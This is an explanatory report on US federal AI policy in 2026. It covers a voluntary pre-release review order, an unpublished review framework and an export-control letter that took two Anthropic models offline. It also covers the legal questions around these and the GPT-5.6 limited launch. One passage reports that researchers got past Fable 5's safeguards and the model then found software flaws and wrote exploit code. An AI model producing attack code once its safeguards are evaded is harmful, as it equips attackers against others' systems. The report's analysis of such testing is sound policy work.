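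The order also makes the work subject to available funds. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Section 5 gives no one an enforceable right, including developers who disagree with the NSA. A hospital that officials leave off the partner list cannot demand a place on it. The section covers claims against "any other person" as well as the government, so the victim of an AI-assisted attack could not use the order to sue a developer for skipping the review.

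The order binds the officials it names but not developers. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order, so the order gives agencies no grounds to fine it and courts nothing to enforce against it. A developer that agrees to take part may still take on obligations if it signs an access agreement with the government, but these would come from that contract rather than the order.

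### The May draft

An earlier version of the order would have asked for more time. It proposed a voluntary review of up to 90 days before release, and the administration delayed it over policy concerns, according to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*. The law firm Jenner & Block says in *New AI Executive Order* that technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for a signing ceremony.

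The change from 90 days to 30 did not affect the order's legal force, because developers could have declined either version. It made taking part cheaper, since a company that holds back a finished model for three months loses three months of sales and gives its competitors time to catch up. But it also left government testers a third of the time to find problems.

The withheld records include a seven-page draft order dated 24 May 2026, though it is not clear whether this is the 90-day version. Bot Mutiny reports that in the draft, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, discuss legal authorities. The government cites this draft as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

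### The reporting rule in President Biden's order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, did impose a duty on companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest models. Like the June order, it was an instruction to officials, but it relied on a power Congress had already given the President. The act allows the President to obtain information from businesses "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and makes wilful refusal a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

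Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected training from theft and sabotage, who owned the model weights, and how the weights were secured. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

Commerce could replace the order's threshold of 10^26 operations with its own definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total power.

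The Biden administration announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel reports from developers. That September, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

Critics questioned whether a law about defence production could be used to regulate AI. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) describes AI as "a reality, not an emergency". The group's foundation had sued for records explaining why Biden had invoked emergency powers. Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the duty to report, before any court had ruled on whether the law could be used this way.

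| | Executive Order 14110 | May 2026 draft | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to developers | Reports on training, security and test results | Early access for up to 90 days | Early access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Could a developer decline? | No; the Defense Production Act sets penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Never signed | In force |

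Biden's order required developers to hand over information, but not to let officials test the model or help choose its first users. The June order goes further by asking for both, but compliance is voluntary, and no statute lets officials require it.

### How the August framework took shape

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios. The index of withheld records lists the final document as seven pages long, dated 31 July 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete.

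The next day, staff from the National Cyber Director's office presented the document to representatives of more than ten companies. 高 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. Forlini reported that it was unclear whether the text was final, because people at the meeting discussed holding another event. The date on the document supports the official's account, although the White House may have changed the text since.

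Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. At the same meeting, officials said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

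### What is known of its terms

The best-known part of the framework is its reported definition of a covered model, which exempts open-weight models. Much less is known about how a review works. The June order required terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, so the framework presumably contains some, but no journalist has reported their wording.

It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters to allies whose testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, rely on developers for early access.

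No single official is in charge either, so a developer that wants to dispute a decision may not know whom to ask. 高 reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, leads the work jointly with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. If so, Commerce has gained a larger role than the order gave it.

Accounts differ on how many smaller companies have seen the document. Forlini's sources said a variety of them attended the August meeting. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both accounts may be right, since a dozen or so companies is a small part of the industry.

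Secrecy is a practical problem for a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that have not been briefed may not opt in because they know too little about it.

Leaving the framework unpublished would also limit the government's ability to enforce it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot penalise people for ignoring a rule that it should have published but did not, unless they actually knew its terms. Only the companies at the August meeting had any notice of the framework.

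### Requests for publication

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, before the companies met. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), asked for answers within 30 days to questions including what the standards are for restricting a model, what legal authority allows it and how a developer can appeal. The senators also asked for the legal basis for changes that officials informally ask developers to make, especially where officials mention a possible export control. They said that a rigorous and predictable process ultimately needs a statute.

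On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group whose foundation had sued over Biden's order. They accept that the government may have good reason to withhold some portions, but argue that the public should know the standards and structure of the review and that Congress needs this information to write its own rules. They also warn that sharing the document only with the largest companies could entrench them. Stan (2026) focuses on this concern in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

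Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September, by which time none of them had produced a record. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the June order classifies only the benchmarking, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. It also argues that the matter is urgent because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

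The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, and all 30 records (60 pages) remain secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework itself: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice. The first is hard to reconcile with a White House official's response when Axios asked about publication in August. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them, which suggests the framework was unclassified. Either the official was speaking loosely, or the government later classified some or all of the document.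 The internal deliberations ground is also hard to apply to a finished document that officials had presented to outside companies.

The case for keeping the partner lists secret is stronger, because they could reveal a developer's customers and show attackers which organisations have the new tools. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### Gaps in a voluntary design

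The Congressional Research Service assessed the order on 9 July, before the framework existed. It saw a benefit in giving agencies time to look for dangerous capabilities before the public gets a model. It also said a voluntary review could miss such capabilities if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short.

The largest developers have cooperated so far. Google, for example, said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. Companies that have never seen the terms seem more likely to refuse.

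The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so the concern about narrow criteria has partly come true. Outsiders can't easily judge whether 30 days is long enough, because they don't know what the testers do with the time or how many of the 30 days they usually get.

The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the review would gather sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems, which would make those systems a target. Companies that take part may get closer cooperation with defence and civilian agencies, but they may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team test results. Under the June order, companies can stop answering these questions. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep this voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

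## The export-control order that took two models offline

Developers can legally decline a request under the June order, but they must comply with export law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

### From launch to shutdown

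On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, which redirect some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had also approved the release.

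Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control only after the company refused. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and the flaws minor. It later reported that every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

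How much that comparison matters depends on what the government is trying to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. A government can restrict only models that add to what an attacker could already do, in which case Anthropic had a strong defence. Or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, on the grounds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The second approach is easier to administer, but nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call dangerous.

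At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.

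Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices. Rozenshtein points out that this could have denied some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards access to the models.

The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed online.

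### The second letter and the lifting of the order

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer. He said that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

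Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes some sense, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. The approved list was probably much shorter than the earlier one. Anthropic called it a "small group", whereas about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

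The department lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to three conditions, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, lists:

- to look for security risks and address them
- to help develop standards for future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

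Anthropic's list of commitments is more specific. The company promised to give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

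None of these commitments involves checking users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, the order's stated purpose. The government seems to have been worried mainly about the safeguards and to have used export law because it allowed quick action.

Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for other partners in the United States and abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to do so.

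### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US controls on goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually controls an item by describing it in a published list, with a classification number and the destinations that require a licence. Any exporter can look up an item and work out whether exporting it requires a licence.

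An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without a change to the list. A company that receives one can apply for a licence or stop the transactions. It can also try to persuade the department to withdraw the letter, as Anthropic did.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to tell a company individually that it needs a licence (50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15)), and it exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments. The letters also get less scrutiny inside the government than licence applications. The State, Defense and Energy departments review those applications, but BIS can send a letter without their formal approval, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review.

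Earlier letters to chip companies restricted dealings with particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the letter to Anthropic unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The government does not publish these letters. The wording of this one is public because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to the department asking it to identify every legal authority it was relying on (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

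### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which is part of the Export Control Reform Act. The statute allows the department to set interim controls, including through individual notices, on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used this power before.

The power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, set out in the same section, that includes a period for public comment. In 2018, the department listed AI among the categories it was considering and invited comments, so it could argue that it had begun the process. But it had not completed the process by identifying frontier models as a category to control. Kessler testified that a letter needs no interagency review, but that does not answer this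 objection, because the statute requires the review earlier, when the government identifies the technology.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific transactions when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter.

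The order covered everyone from Canadian hospitals to Anthropic's own researchers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this regulation odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help with. The department could reply that a ban limited to Chinese users would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in a third country. That supports a control on more than a few countries, but it is a weaker justification for covering identified employees of friendly governments or of Anthropic itself.

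In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

### Is a model "technology"?

Both grounds hold only if export law covers the model. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to commodities, software and technology. The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A design for a missile engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine.

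Model weights fit this definition best, because nobody can run the model without them. The Biden administration took this view in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list as technology, under a new classification, 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

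The June letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department has treated an AI model as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify the item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, which leaves a gap in the argument that they are controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and refers to things like engineering models.

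The department could instead classify a model as software. It would then not need to identify another item, but the order would be weaker inside the United States, because the rules on foreign nationals there cover only technology and source code.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The clearest kind of export is sending an item out of the country. Under US law, a company also exports controlled technology or source code when it releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

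"Release" has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary discussion of AI, because a release has to reveal the technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

A user who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, the user has received no technology, however useful the answer is. The table compares how the June letter and the department's earlier approach would treat five hypothetical people.

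| Person | Licence needed under the June letter? | Licence needed under the earlier approach? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Chicago who sends a prompt | No | No |
| French citizen on a work visa in Chicago who sends a prompt | Yes, as a deemed export | No; the answer does not reveal the model |
| French citizen in Paris who sends a prompt | Yes, as an export | No; the model stays in the United States |
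| US citizen in Paris who sends a prompt | Apparently, because the letter covers any destination | No; the model stays in the United States |
| French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who handles the weights | Yes, as a deemed export | Yes, if the weights are controlled |

The last case is the government's strongest. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat direct access to weights as different from using the model. If the order had covered only the weights, ordinary customers could have kept using Fable 5.

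Three advisory opinions make the department's position harder to defend. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, provided they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says the industry has widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in late June. Advisory opinions are guidance, so the department can change its mind. It could also argue that a model capable of writing attack code is unlike the business software it had in mind. But the opinions are good evidence of what the regulations meant before the dispute began.

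The rule on object code also counts against the department, but only for foreign users in the United States. Programmers write source code, and other software turns it into object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, although sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. Weights resemble object code because a computer can run them but people can hardly read them, and an ordinary user doesn't even receive the weights.

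Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software, which exempts widely distributed programs from the regulations. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence. It seems weaker than the others, and the exception fits an open-weight model much better, since Anthropic had given the public access to a service but had not distributed a copy of the model. Mythos 5 would be even harder to describe as published, because only selected partners could use it.

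Together, these rules make it doubtful that answering a prompt is an export or a release. But they do not exempt the weights themselves, and a court might give the department more leeway on national security than a plain reading of the regulations suggests.

### The best replies for the department

The department can point to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce most of a model's abilities, the government can argue that giving access has much the same effect as handing over the technology. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

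Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, and the regulations still don't treat releasing object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be far more practical for a well-funded laboratory than reconstructing source code. But distilling a model produces new weights that behave like the original, not a copy of Anthropic's weights. The distillation argument would also support limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on all foreign access, since a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet is not distilling anything.

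Rozenshtein offers the department another theory, which applies to a model's answers instead of the model itself. An answer may count as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It also fits the government's stated worry about hacking.

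The theory is hard to apply to the whole model, however, because most of its answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they would help with. It also questions whether the department can control answers that do not exist yet, since BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

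Kessler gave the department's fullest public defence in July, when he told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Even if the evaluation justified the government's concern, it would not settle the legal question of whether a foreign user's prompt leads to an export.

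### Penalties for ignoring the order

Anthropic could not safely have kept the models online while it argued about the law. A wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving that the company meant to break the rules.

The fixed maximum for a civil fine has risen to $374,474 per violation, according to Compute Law Blog, but the alternative maximum of twice the transaction's value is higher for a large equipment sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a February settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, which had shipped about $126 million of machinery to China without the required licences. The company agreed to pay about $252 million, the most the statute allowed.

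For an AI subscription, the fixed sum of about $374,000 per violation matters far more, because doubling the value of a $20 subscription gives only $40. If each foreign customer counted as one violation, serving 1,000 of them would expose a developer to a maximum fine of about $374 million. No court has decided how to count violations when a model answers prompts, and counting each prompt separately would produce absurdly large fines. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so even a cautious estimate of the fine gave it a strong reason to comply.

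Losing its export privileges could also hurt a developer that needs to send equipment or technical information to offices and suppliers abroad.

### Limits on going to court

A developer cannot challenge an is-informed letter under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue when they think a federal agency has misread the law. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review (50 U.S.C. 4821).

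A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its statutory power. The second argument is difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the department's decision to put it on the Entity List, and the federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. A court could therefore find the department's reading of "release" unconvincing and still decline to stop the order.

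A company could also defy the order and contest the civil penalty at an agency hearing. It would be relying on an untested legal argument, and would risk its business and the prosecution of its executives.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company, filed the first challenge to the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The company was an Anthropic customer that had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also raised claims about emergency powers and the protection of informational materials.

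Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). It sued less than two weeks after the models went offline, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The department lifted the order a week after the filing.

Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, links that decision to the return of international access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question the court never ruled on.

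The case could have continued after the order was lifted. Federal courts normally dismiss a dispute when nothing is left to decide, but they make exceptions when the government could easily repeat what it did, or when a dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a court to rule. Legion could have argued that both exceptions applied. Because it withdrew, no court ruled on those arguments either, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to cite.

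### What Congress or a published rule could settle

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, including over the internet, to items that the export regulations cover. The department would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt is an export.

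Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency already has. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Even if it became law, the department would still have to show that a model is an item covered by the regulations. A published classification could settle this. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items the department wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that applies neural networks to satellite and aerial images. BIS could publish the technical features that bring an AI model under control, and the same test would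 apply to every developer. But a classification alone would not settle whether a foreign user's prompt counts as an export.

The department's most recent rule takes neither step. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. The department has therefore limited remote use by controlling shipments of physical chips, which are clearly exports.

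The same rule formally removed classification 4E091, the control list's only entry for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The list now has no specific entry for frontier models, but the department can still send a developer a letter.

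## Whether voluntary review works as a licence

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline because of the Commerce Department's letter. OpenAI had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners and delayed the wider launch pending official approval. The June order required neither the limited release nor the approval, so this release is the main test of whether a voluntary review can work like a licence.

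### The GPT-5.6 release

According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch and told them which partners were taking part. Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. Officials who worried about Mythos therefore had similar reasons to worry about Sol.

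OpenAI agreed reluctantly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted a short-term limit as the best route to a broad launch within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The Information reported that Altman also told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as summarised in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

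The preview reached about 20 vetted partners. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the Commerce Department cleared the models for wide release on 8 July. This was twelve days after the limited launch.

The government's request went further than the June order. Under the order, the government asks for access before a model reaches trusted partners, but it does not ask the developer to delay the public launch once partners have the model. The order also gives Commerce only an advisory role, yet Commerce gave the clearance. The August framework did not exist yet. The episode is therefore better evidence of what officials could get by asking than of how the order's review works.

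### The record since July

Much less is known about later releases. The government has withheld its records on the scheme, so there is no official account of which models went through review or how long it took. The index of those records shows that officials sent the first list of cleared partners the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. They were still sending lists ten weeks after approving GPT-5.6 for wide release, although several lists may concern the same model.

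The evidence is indirect, apart from Google's early access for 3.5 Flash Cyber and Anthropic's promise of access to future models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT* lists on several paid plans, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to the public. If officials reviewed these models, the reviews did not keep them off the market. But their availability doesn't show how long the government had them or whether it asked for changes.

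The clearest refusal on record is Anthropic's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its June release. The binding letter followed. If another developer has declined a review since then, the public might never know, because the June order does not require either side to report it.

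### The argument that the steps add up to a licence

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step did. The government restricted Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, approved its broad launch and then completed a framework it would not publish. In Conner's view, the President now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and developers comply because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

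Conner also worries about abuse and gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or they could delay a model that competes with one from a company in which the President's family has invested. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

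Transformer reached a similar conclusion before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It argues that officials wanted Fable 5 offline for everyone and used an order about foreigners because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. If that was the real condition, Anthropic could not have met it by improving its safeguards. Transformer supports some government power to block dangerous models but objects to using it without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

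Even without a threat, a developer may also feel bound to take part. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the benchmark is classified, so a company has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Taking part also gives the company a say in which organisations get early access, which is commercially valuable.

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a slower process, in which a widely adopted voluntary scheme becomes a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a careful company. If most developers submit their models for review, one that doesn't could find it harder to defend itself if an attack victim sues for negligence.

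### The argument that review is still voluntary

The case against treating voluntary review as a licence starts with the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty for refusing. Developers were also willing to cooperate before the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI said in the first week of June that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing before release since 2024.

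This is good evidence that the companies accept testing, but weaker evidence that they accept limits on who can buy a finished model, since OpenAI had planned an open launch and objected to the restriction. OpenAI's promise in June also came after the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business over a contract dispute.

Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Reddy cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that American laboratories would probably join to prevent stricter rules later. Government testers might also find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. And a company that expects clearance within weeks may prefer waiting to arguing.

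Reddy thinks that, after what happened to Anthropic, a laboratory is unlikely to decline review in the hope that the government would not escalate. That seems right for a developer whose model has strong hacking abilities and many foreign users. Declining looks safer for a developer of a less capable model, because officials would find an emergency order harder to justify.

The informal system leaves both the company and the government in a weaker position than an ordinary licence would. A licensing statute would normally give an applicant published criteria and a decision it could appeal. OpenAI got neither, so officials had more freedom than most licensing agencies do. But they had less power to punish a refusal. If OpenAI had launched to everyone on 26 June, it would have broken no licensing rule, and officials would have needed another law to stop it.

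### Leverage without a licensing law

Export law is the quickest option. The Commerce Department could send its next is-informed letter before a model is released. A developer that cannot check its users' nationality would then face the same choice as Anthropic, but without a product already on the market.

The government is also a large customer. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of War (the Pentagon) worth up to $200 million. The government can generally choose another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms, and the risk of losing such a contract gives the government influence over the company's unrelated decisions, including when to release a model.

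A "supply chain risk" designation goes further, because it can also stop government contractors from using a company's products. The Pentagon imposed one on Anthropic in March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company.

### The supply-chain-risk litigation

The dispute was about contract terms, not the release of a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

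On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

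The Pentagon's formal designation relied on two procurement statutes. Challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252.

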